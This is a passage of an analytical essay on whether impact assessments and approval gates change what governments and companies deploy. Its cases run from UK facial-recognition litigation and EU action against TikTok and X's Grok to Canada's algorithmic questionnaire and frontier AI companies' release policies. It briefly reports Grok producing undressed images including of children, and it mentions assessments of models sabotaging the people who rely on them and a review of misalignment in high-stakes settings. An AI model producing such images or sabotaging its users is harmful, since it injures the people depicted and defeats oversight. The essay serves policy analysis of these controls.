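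Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they submit the paper elsewhere. The same problem could arise with AI models if a company can take a model that one assessor has criticised to another who doesn't know about the criticism.

### What English courts will and won't stop

Britain's equality duty gives courts some power to block government decisions, but only when somebody sues. In the 2008 *Brown* case, a disabled woman challenged the government's decision to close 2,500 post offices. She argued that ministers had not properly considered disabled people and had failed to carry out an equality impact assessment.

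The judges wrote, in a line lawyers have quoted ever since, that the duty must be exercised "in substance, with rigour and with an open mind", and is not a question of "ticking boxes". But the woman lost. The judges held that the law did not require a formal assessment or any particular result. Officials had studied how closures would affect disabled customers and had consulted disability charities, so they had met the duty in substance, even though they accepted that they had not specifically considered it.

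Edelman found the opposite in American employment cases, where judges often accepted a procedure without asking whether it worked. Here the judges excused a missing document because they were satisfied with the underlying reasoning. But a court willing to excuse missing paperwork can also find it easier to accept a decision that has already been made.

The case also came too late. Most of the closures were complete by the time the court ruled, and it said that even if she had won, declaring the decision unlawful would have been "wildly impractical".

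A challenge to police facial recognition was more successful. Between 2017 and 2019, South Wales Police used cameras at about 50 public events to compare passing faces with a watchlist of wanted and vulnerable people, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice, brought the case. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five complaints in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020).

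The force had assessed the effects on privacy and equality. Its privacy assessment failed because it wrongly assumed that the cameras were lawful; the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, notes that the assessment otherwise passed. This part of the ruling therefore added little to the separate finding that the rules were too loose.

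The equality ruling did more to change what the police had to find out. The force had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer withheld its training data for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse a public body from its own duty.

An officer had reviewed 290 alerts for bias, of which 208 were wrong. He found that 98.5% of the people wrongly matched were white and concluded there was no sign of racial bias. The court rejected this because nobody knew the ethnic makeup of the crowd that had passed the cameras. The officer's figures imply that about three of the wrong matches involved people from other ethnic groups. If those groups made up 1.5% of the crowd, their risk of a wrong match was similar to everyone else's, but if they made up only 0.5%, it was almost three times as high. The police could not calculate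 each group's risk because the system deleted unmatched faces almost immediately to protect privacy.

### What the police did next

The court did not ban the cameras. It declared that the force had acted unlawfully on the three points but held that their use had been proportionate, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales Press Summary* (2020). The force did not appeal. It resumed trial deployments, as reported in Police Professional's *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*, and had the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, test the software.

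The results came out in April 2023, and the force announced it would resume using the cameras, according to ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023). The laboratory had found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups when the software was set to require a close match, but at looser settings it was more likely to match black people wrongly. In South Wales Chronicle's *commitment to facial recognition technology reaffirmed* (2023), the chief constable said that nothing in the judgment had fundamentally undermined the technology and that the force now had stronger policies and guidance.

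This assessment was more than box-ticking, because the bias test produced information that nobody had before and gave the force a reason to avoid the looser settings. A result showing bias at every setting would have been very hard to ignore. Still, it is partly fair to say that the police lost in court, improved their documents and went back to what they were doing.

But the improvement came only after Bridges sued and then appealed. The test was done six years after the first deployment, though the police could have commissioned it in 2017.

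### Regulators that act after a launch

Snap released its chatbot, My AI, to all Snapchat users, many of them teenagers, in April 2023. That October the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, said in a preliminary notice that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks, particularly to children, before launch. A final notice could have made Snap stop offering the chatbot in the UK until it had done a proper assessment.

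After Snap revised its assessment, the regulator closed the case in May 2024, saying Snap had reviewed the risks more thoroughly and shown that it had appropriate safeguards. The chatbot stayed available throughout. The threat produced a better assessment, but to know whether it also produced a safer chatbot, we would have to compare the safeguards before October 2023 with those afterwards. If Snap already had most of these safeguards, the regulator mainly got the company to describe them properly.

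TikTok gave up a rewards programme altogether. In April 2024 it launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, where the app gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year, and also before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission said TikTok had not assessed the programme before launching it, although it might be addictive, especially for children.

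The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August it made a legally binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to bring it back in another form.

This is the clearest case here of a regulator changing a product. It is weaker evidence about assessments, because the Commission objected to the rewards as well as to the missing assessment. If TikTok had submitted a polished assessment in March, the Commission would have had to show that the programme was too harmful, which is harder than showing that an assessment is missing. TikTok also had little to lose from withdrawing a new feature in two countries.

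### Grok and the assessment that left it out

The Commission is now applying the same law to a product that matters much more to its owner. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its AI chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

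X had published three annual risk assessments by then, and none assessed Grok. Vergnolle, who has studied how the two services are connected, argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that the law required X to include it. The reports did cover child sexual abuse material in general. In one, X called it a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a low risk because it believed its controls were working.

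The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026. X restricted the feature that month under pressure from the public and several governments, but the Commission had still not reached a decision in early December, more than ten months later. In TikTok's case, it obtained a binding commitment within four months.

One possible reason for the difference is that TikTok settled, which is much faster than proving a breach. Another, which Vergnolle points to, is intense pressure from the US government to enforce the law less strictly. Two cases are too few to separate these reasons, but they suggest that the power to stop a product works best when the company doesn't care much about it.

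A regulator reading X's reports would also have had trouble spotting the problem, because a report gives no sign of a risk the company left out. Platforms now publish these assessments every year along with outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found the documents so long and legalistic that they built an AI tool to search them. It would help if regulators began with a list of the features each platform launched that year and checked which ones the assessment covered.

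### Going round the gate

The simplest way to avoid a review that can block a launch is to decide that it doesn't apply, as X did when it omitted Grok. The European Commission has done something similar with its own laws.

In 2015 the European Commission replaced its Impact Assessment Board with the stronger Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which includes experts from outside the Commission. A proposal that needs an impact assessment now normally also needs a positive opinion from the board. After two negative opinions, it can go ahead only if the Commission's political leaders allow it.

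The board used this power in 2021 on a plan to make companies check their suppliers for environmental damage and human rights abuses. It rejected the assessment twice, partly because it thought the Commission had not shown that the problem required such broad rules. The board could not stop the Commission from proposing the law in February 2022, but the proposal left out small and medium-sized companies and narrowed the planned duties of company directors. The board's objections seem to have contributed to these changes, though business groups had also lobbied for them.

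In February 2025 the Commission proposed cutting back the same law, along with rules on sustainability reporting. This time it considered the matter urgent and did no impact assessment, so the board had nothing to reject. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found in November 2025 that the way the Commission had prepared this and two other urgent proposals amounted to maladministration. The Ombudsman cannot overturn a proposal, and EU lawmakers agreed on the cuts the following month.

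A strict approval requirement can lead to more exemptions. If an assessment takes a year and the board may reject it twice, an official with an urgent proposal has a strong reason to seek a waiver. Some proposals are urgent, so banning waivers would be a mistake. It would be better to have someone outside the department decide whether a proposal is urgent enough for a waiver, and to require the assessment within a year of adoption, while lawmakers can still correct the law.

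The other way past a gate is to correct the document without changing the project. This is easiest when the gatekeeper can refuse only because the document is poor, as in Snap's case. Canada's Treasury Board secretariat could approve spending proposals even when their gender analyses were weak. A gatekeeper can make it harder to pass with corrections alone by asking the applicant to list what has changed in the project since the last draft. If nothing has changed, the original design may have been good enough, but the applicant should have to explain why.

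### A duty to assess and a duty to stop

Most of the laws discussed so far require an organisation to assess a risk but leave it free to accept the risk afterwards. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal described the equality duty as one "of process and not outcome". It defended such duties because good procedures tend to lead to better decisions and make public bodies more accountable. But the police might have satisfied this duty if they had tested the software, found some bias and carefully explained why they wanted to use it anyway, even though they could still have broken the separate law against discrimination.

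Other laws forbid a project if its risk is too high. Under the EU's Habitats Directive, authorities may approve a project that could affect a protected natural site only once they are certain that it will not damage the site's integrity. They may make an exception if the project serves an overriding public interest and has no alternative. A developer who writes an excellent report showing serious damage makes approval less likely, while under the US National Environmental Policy Act the same report could allow the project to proceed.

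California's legislature passed an AI bill of this kind in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a catastrophe. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in December 2026, is simpler because it prohibits a particular use without requiring anyone to estimate a risk. Vergnolle doubts that adding such bans is better than vigorously enforcing the existing rules, and an unenforced ban would do little. But a ban removes one of X's defences, since a company can't comply with it by writing a better report.

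In the earlier worked example, a system flagged by the test had about a 30% chance of being harmful, and launching was worthwhile only if that chance was below about 9%. A company that only has a duty to assess can report the 30% and launch, but a company with a duty not to launch above 9% has to cancel, even if the public would bear most of the harm.

A limit gives the company a reason to lower its risk estimate. Nobody can measure the chance of a rare catastrophe precisely, so a few reasonable-sounding changes to the assumptions can turn an estimate of 12% into 8%. A duty to assess gives less reason to do this, because a high estimate doesn't stop the launch. An independent estimate is therefore more necessary with a limit. A limit also works better when lawmakers define it by something an assessor can observe, such as whether a model completes a dangerous task under specified conditions.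 AI companies' own launch rules often take this form.

A fixed limit can also stop projects that are worth the risk. A medical system with a 10% chance of causing some harm may still prevent many more deaths than it causes. The exception in the Habitats Directive is meant for such cases, and the developer must then show that the benefits justify the damage.

### A fair test of a gate

None of these cases compares similar projects with and without a gate. Stanford could make the comparison fairly cheaply. The panel would review every proposal and send comments as usual. Among projects of moderate concern, the university would randomly choose half and require them to satisfy the panel before receiving money. The other half would receive the comments only as advice. Projects that seriously worried the panel would stay out of the experiment, because funding them without a satisfactory answer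 would be irresponsible.

A year later, people who did not know which group a project was in would compare the original proposal with the research actually done. They could use the categories from the conference study: no change, a change of wording, or a change to the methods or procedures. If the gate increased changes of wording but not changes to methods or procedures, the paperwork view would be right about this kind of gate.

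The experiment would need more projects than one university's grant programme funds in a year. Suppose advice alone changes the research in 17% of projects and a binding review doubles that to 34%. Researchers would need about 100 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Stanford's first year included 35 small grants. At that rate, Stanford alone would need nearly six years, even if every grant qualified. Six universities of similar size could do it in about a year.

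For commercial products, researchers could study features that a company launches in several countries at about the same time. If the EU can suspend a feature for lacking an assessment and another country cannot, researchers could compare the two countries' versions at launch and six months later. Companies adapt products to local markets for many reasons, so the comparison should also include features too minor to need an assessment. If risky features had more safeguards in the EU than elsewhere, and minor features differed much less, the power to suspend features would probably be changing the products as well as the paperwork.

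## Do published questionnaires change what governments deploy?

Publishing an assessment is a milder remedy than giving someone the power to reject it. Publication is meant to make officials take more care, or drop a bad idea, because journalists, lawyers and the people affected can read what they wrote. Canada's federal government has relied mainly on this approach since April 2019, when its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect. A department that uses an automated system in decisions about people's legal rights, privileges or interests must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results.

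The directive covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, and older ones that they significantly change. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* interprets it broadly, to include tools that only give a score or a summary of an application to the officer who makes the decision. Under New York City's hiring law, by contrast, an employer can avoid the audit by saying that the score carries little weight.

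### How the Canadian questionnaire works

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk questions, worth up to 169 points, cover the project, the algorithm, the data, the decision and the effects on people. The mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, cover whom the department consulted and how it will protect data quality, fair procedure and privacy.

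The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels. The table shows what each level required in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | The system | Nobody |
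| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system | Nobody |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | The department's most senior official |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | The Treasury Board |

From Level II upwards, the department must also analyse how the system affects different groups and explain any refusal to the person affected. The government amended the directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of that amendment, required the senior manager in charge of the programme to approve systems at Levels I and II.

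So only a Level IV system needs approval from outside the department that wants it. An early Government of Canada draft, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, would have required a government-wide review board to approve every system from Level II upwards.

Departments should complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of design and again just before launch. They publish the second version and must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

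### One point of mitigation can remove the human

If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score, which can lower the level. Below 80%, it deducts nothing.

Suppose a department plans a tool that decides benefit claims, and the tool scores 94 out of 169 for risk.

| Mitigation points (out of 77) | Deduction | Final risk score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
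| 61 (79%) | None | 94 (56%) | III |
| 62 (81%) | 14.1 | 79.9 (47%) | II |

With the extra point, the department no longer needs its most senior official's approval, and the tool may refuse claims without a human making the final decision. Rewarding mitigation makes sense, but this rule rewards departments for having some safeguards by letting them drop others. Departments also get no credit for going from 30 points to 61, or from 62 to 77. A gradual deduction would give them a reason to add each safeguard.

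Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could consult nobody and still reach 62.

The deduction matters most at the top of the scale. It moves a system with a raw score from 76% to 88% down from Level IV to Level III, so the system no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval. A department with good marks for mitigation therefore needs outside approval only if its system's raw score is in roughly the top eighth of the range.

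Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it means that not knowing can lower the risk score. In the example, not knowing the answers to questions worth 10 points could reduce the score from 94 to 84, just under 50%, which would put the tool at Level II without any mitigation. South Wales Police had never checked whether its cameras made more mistakes with some groups than others, and a questionnaire scored this way could make such ignorance look like low risk. Giving unknown answers the highest risk score would encourage departments to find out.

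This does not prove that Canadian departments manipulate their scores. Researchers could check whether published scores cluster at or just above 62 mitigation points, but some of that clustering might come from departments that added real safeguards to reach the threshold.

### How many systems have an assessment

Departments published few assessments at first. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies found five in 2022, as they report in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. A government briefing had counted more than 300 federal AI projects in 2019–20. Bitar and colleagues, who worked on the policy at the Treasury Board's secretariat, blamed the low number partly on the pandemic and on departments that may not have known about the directive.

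By April 2024, the public register of assessments had 18 entries, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Independent researchers had by then listed 303 uses of AI in Canadian government agencies, as they reported in The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*.

Eighteen is about 6% of 303, but outsiders cannot work out a compliance rate because they cannot tell how many of the 303 systems the directive covers. Many may be research projects, older systems, or tools that play no part in decisions about individuals, and some institutions, including the tax agency, are outside the directive. New York's hiring audits have the same problem.

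In November 2025 the Canadian government published its own list of more than 400 AI systems in 42 institutions (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The list includes early experiments as well as systems in daily use. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% were for internal use. An internal tool can still affect the public, for example if it helps an officer assess a visa application.

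Das and colleagues also found that the entries gave much more information about what the technology could do than about how staff used their judgement, what training they needed or how they handled uncertainty. They warn that such registers could become a "performative compliance exercise". People can learn from a register that a system exists and still have no way to challenge it.

The register could at least solve the counting problem if it linked each system to its published assessment or stated why the system doesn't need one. Officials compiled the register partly from those assessments, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, so they could easily add this information. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, asks for such links and says that the assessments are supposed to be on the government's open data site "and some are".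 The government consulted the public on improving the register in early 2026.

### Late publication and hand-picked reviewers

The original directive did not say when departments had to publish, and Bitar and colleagues found that some assessments appeared only after the system was in use. Publishing then can still inform people, but their objections come too late to affect the launch. Departments also did not have to publish expert reviews or complete them before launch. The 2023 amendment closed both gaps in the rules by requiring departments to publish the assessment, and the expert review or a plain summary of it, before the system goes into use.

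However, the department still chooses its own reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A reviewer can be an academic, an official from another part of government, or a paid contractor, who may want more work from the department. Under the 2023 version of the directive, a department could publish the system's specifications in an academic journal instead of commissioning a review. The draft of the 2025 amendment removed this option.

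The government's general rules allow consequences for noncompliance ranging from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but by the 2022 review the secretariat had not disciplined anyone over the directive.

The government has reviewed its own rules unusually often. At first it had to review them every six months, which was too often. The changes from the first review took more than 18 months to finalise, and Bitar and colleagues said the constant reviewing left their team less time to help departments follow the rules. The government now has to review them every two years.

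The questionnaire has grown from about 57 questions in its first, archived version to 85 in a later one and 106 today. Some additions are valuable. Since 2023 it has included questions about why the department wants to automate and whether it considered doing the work manually, which could lead someone to abandon a project. But more questions won't help much if the manager who wants the system can give poor answers and proceed anyway.

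The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) addressed enforcement more directly. It proposed that before each launch, a senior manager send the secretariat a signed summary of how the system met the rules, and that the secretariat publish an annual overview. Departments would also record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overruled the system, and use these records to correct it, which would give Canada the beginnings of a feedback loop. But the review also proposed dropping the duty to publish the government's own source code, which would make it harder for outsiders to check a department's answers.

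### Has an assessment stopped anything?

No public record seems to show a Canadian department dropping or substantially changing a system because of its Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because departments publish the final assessment just before launch, and one that saw a problem early and dropped the system would publish nothing. But the directive requiring these assessments has been in force for more than seven years, and the government would have good reason to publicise a success.

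Publication has been more useful to people outside government. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in Vancouver, has used the published files to explain how the immigration department sorts visa applications. Applicants never see this sorting, and without the files a lawyer would have to rely on slow requests for government records.

A published assessment can help a lawyer ask better questions about a system, but the client still needs a legal ground for challenging the decision. In 2023 Canada's Federal Court upheld the refusal of a work permit to a man who had objected to Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process applications. The court answered that an officer had made the decision.

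Amsterdam provides a much clearer example of an assessment stopping a system. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people, so the developers adjusted it. In 2023 the city tried the new version on real applications. The new version was biased against Dutch citizens and women, and it was not clearly better than the city's caseworkers. The city abandoned it, as Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025.

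The Amsterdam officials kept the trial small, measured the errors for each group, and were willing to accept a bad result. A council representing welfare recipients had also opposed the project. Before the trial, the city could have truthfully answered "yes" to a questionnaire asking whether it had taken steps to reduce bias, but the trial showed that those steps had not worked.

### What auditors found in the Netherlands and Australia

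Only someone with access to an organisation's internal records can reliably identify which assessments are missing from those it publishes. The Netherlands Court of Audit has done this for Dutch central government. In 2022 it examined nine algorithms and found that only three met its basic requirements. One of the other six was a police system for predicting where crimes would occur, which the police had not checked for bias.

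In October 2024 the same auditors reported on a survey of 70 government organisations, which together listed 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% were in the public algorithm register.

Australia's national auditors reported in February 2025 that the tax office had not completed ethics assessments for 74% of the AI models it was already using, even though its own policy was to assess them. The audit covered only the tax office, which agreed to the auditors' recommendations.

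Unlike the Canadian and New York figures, both audits give a proper compliance rate, because the auditors could ask for a full list of systems before counting the assessments. Neither audit proves that the missing assessments would have changed anything. Canada's gender analysis has had three audits of this kind, and its Algorithmic Impact Assessment would benefit from one.

### The American rule to assess or stop

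The US rule for federal agencies is stricter than Canada's. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI by 3 April 2026 or stop using it. The safeguards include testing before use, a written impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Canada's directive requires departments to complete an assessment, but it does not require those that skip it to switch the system off.

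The American rule gives agencies two main ways out of its requirements. One is a waiver, which an agency's own chief AI officer can grant for a particular system on the grounds that applying a safeguard would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably disrupt critical operations. The officer must explain the waiver in writing and report it to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. This is better than a silent exemption, but the officer works for the agency that wants to keep the system.

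The agency can also decide that a system is not high-impact. The rule covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people, so an agency may argue that a risk score is only one factor among several. That argument would not work under Canada's directive, which covers any tool that assists a decision. A rule that combined Canada's scope with the American duty to stop using a system would be much harder to avoid.

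Deadlines can also slip. The previous administration told agencies to put similar safeguards in place by December 2024 but allowed extensions of up to a year, so some systems may have run for well over a year after that first deadline without the full set.

Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI, so researchers could study the rule's effect by looking for high-impact systems that disappeared around April 2026. They would have to check what happened to each one, because an agency that listed 40 high-impact systems one year and 25 the next might have shut down 15 or merely reclassified them. Agencies also retire software because a contract ends or a better product arrives, so the inventory would need to give the reason for each retirement.

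### Would a clearer document help?

Perhaps published assessments have little effect because they are too hard to read. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) introduces a short card that describes an AI system's benefits, risks, safeguards and data in plain language, and compares it with a full report containing similar information. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public.

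Each participant read a card about one hypothetical supermarket system and a report about another. One system let customers pay by showing their face, and the other read licence plates in the car park. After reading each document, they wrote an email arguing for or against the system. Two of the researchers, who did not know which document a participant had used, scored the emails from 1 to 5.

Emails based on the card scored 3.33 on average, compared with 2.12 for those based on the report. People also finished faster with the card. Compliance experts, for example, took about seven and a half minutes with it and ten with the report. Most participants preferred the card, though some thought it too simple for a complex decision.

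This is good evidence that a card helps people make an argument. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers designed the card themselves and the scoring rewarded emails that covered risks and safeguards, which the card set out prominently.

The experiment did not test whether the card leads to better decisions. Participants could recommend or reject either system, and the researchers scored how well they justified their choice, not whether it was right. The participants also had no job or budget at stake. A useful follow-up would hide a serious fault in half the documents, such as a much higher error rate for one group, and test whether readers of the card reject the faulty system more often. A short card might make the fault easier to notice, or it might leave out the detail that reveals it.

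Even a clear improvement in that test would mostly help organisations where the reader has some power, because a manager who has already decided to launch can ignore a well-argued email.

### Records that would show an effect

Canada could produce much better evidence by publishing more of what its departments already write. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design and again before launch, but need to publish only the second version. If they published both, readers could tell whether the system had changed or the department had only described the same safeguards at greater length. The system would have changed if, for example, the first version described a tool that refuses claims automatically and the second had an officer review every refusal.

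The department would also have to say why it made the change, since the reason might have been cost, a technical problem or a lawyer's advice. The most convincing evidence would be a dated written objection from the approving official or the expert reviewer, followed by a different design. Conditional approvals would count too, if the department later recorded whether it had met the conditions.

Abandoned projects also need a record, so departments could publish a short entry for each system they assessed and then dropped, with the last assessment and the main reason for dropping it. Software projects often fail for reasons unrelated to assessment, so researchers would have to compare how often these systems were dropped with how often similar projects that needed no assessment were.

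Officials might be less frank in a first draft if they knew the public would read it while the system was still being designed. The government could delay publishing that draft until the department launches or abandons the system. An auditor could read the drafts in the meantime, which would make it harder for the department to rewrite the first one later.

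## How AI companies' rules connect test results to release

Canada's questionnaire turns a score into a fixed list of requirements. The first frontier safety frameworks, which AI companies began publishing in 2023, worked similarly. If a model had a listed dangerous capability, the company would hold it back until certain safeguards were in place. Since then, the companies have replaced many of these fixed requirements with judgements by their executives, while lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have begun to make the frameworks legally binding.

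### Claude Mythos 5.1 from testing to launch

Anthropic assesses four dangers under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model might help someone with basic scientific training make a known chemical or biological weapon, replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, sabotage the work of people who rely on the model, or automate AI research.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports one round of these assessments. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations get Mythos, which blocks fewer requests about biology.

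Anthropic combined automated tests with trials by experts. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic considered notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions, while experts averaged 0.22. But when asked to design DNA that would evade gene synthesis companies' screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

None of these scores triggered anything automatically. Anthropic concluded that the model might have crossed the threshold for known weapons and, as with earlier models, treated it as if it had. For such models, the policy requires safeguards at least as strong as those the company already uses, including software that blocks dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. Anthropic was going to apply these anyway, so a higher score would have changed nothing. Testing in this case comes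 close to box-ticking, but that does little harm when the company has already chosen the cautious option.

The threshold for new weapons left more to judgement. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed it, because the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts would catch. Biology experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 out of 4. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0. Anthropic defines this threshold in words, so someone has to decide whether such mixed ratings mean a model has crossed it. Anthropic applied extra biology safeguards anyway.

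The next version received the same decision two months later. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz calls these assessments "a function of vibes" but accepts that most of the resulting decisions are good.

The AI research threshold looks more precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that doubling is measured against the pace before AI contributed much. Suppose that pace was 10 units a year, and progress would now have slowed to 6 without AI but runs at 12 with it. AI has doubled what the pace would otherwise be, but 12 is only 1.2 times the earlier pace, so the model does not cross the threshold. Anthropic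 uses the earlier pace because it wants to catch runaway acceleration rather than steady progress.

The distinction is sensible, but a company that refines a threshold as its models approach it will always look as though it is changing the rule to suit itself. In February 2026 Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out an earlier version of this threshold with confidence. Mowshowitz thinks the company should have treated the November model as crossing it. The decision matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model apply only once this threshold is reached.

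### Who decides, and who finds out when

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. The company needs their approval only when its case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous.

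The company publishes a system card with each new model and a redacted risk report covering all its models every three to six months. Outside review of a risk report is required only if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the published version leaves out important information, although the trust can ask for a review at any time.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, is one such outside opinion. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Their review appeared on 20 October, seven weeks after the date of the Mythos 5.1 system card, so its publication could not have influenced that launch.

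Anthropic also promises to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. This review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which makes it the kind of audit Michael Power criticised.

OpenAI's process, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has more formal steps. The company tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before release, a model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its internal safety group or decide without waiting for it, and the board's safety committee can reverse the leadership's decision.

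A "High" finding therefore compels OpenAI to act, but its leaders judge whether the company has done enough. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't set a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

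Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one to give earlier warning. A model that reaches the threshold must get a closer assessment and a response plan. If the assessors think the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may consist of changing the threshold. That is reasonable when the threshold was badly set, but it means that reaching the threshold requires more analysis and not necessarily any change to the model.

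A model that reaches a critical level needs a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google will release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that argument. As written, this rule can block a release, but the framework's governance section is a single paragraph that names no committee or executive. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin.

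| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a test result compels | Little by itself; experts weigh it with other evidence | Little by itself; an internal group weighs it | An alert compels closer analysis |
| What a crossed threshold compels | The safeguards in the company's plan, and a published risk analysis | Safeguards that leaders judge sufficient | A finding that the remaining risk is acceptable |
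| Who decides on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An internal "governance function" |
| Who can overrule | Board and trust must approve if the case relies on rivals' risks | The board's safety committee | Nobody named in the governance section |
| Main publication | System card at launch, regular risk reports | System card at launch | Model card |

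### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, went further. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. From October 2024, however, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a reckless competitor had already made the world more dangerous.

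In February 2026 Anthropic moved this reasoning from the footnote to the centre of the policy. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to do the latter alone. It commits to delay a model that crosses the AI research threshold in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them.

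Neither promise applies if a competitor is about as advanced as Anthropic and much less careful. This may well be the most likely situation, and it is the one in which Anthropic would lose the most by stopping. The company says it would still strongly consider a pause, but it argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will determine how fast AI develops.

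OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". The December 2023 version of its rules applied this limit to a model's score after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards worked well enough. The bigger change was a new clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has built or released a highly capable model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

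Google's first framework, in May 2024, said that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put it on hold or take other precautions. The current version lets assessors consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when they judge whether a release adds much risk.

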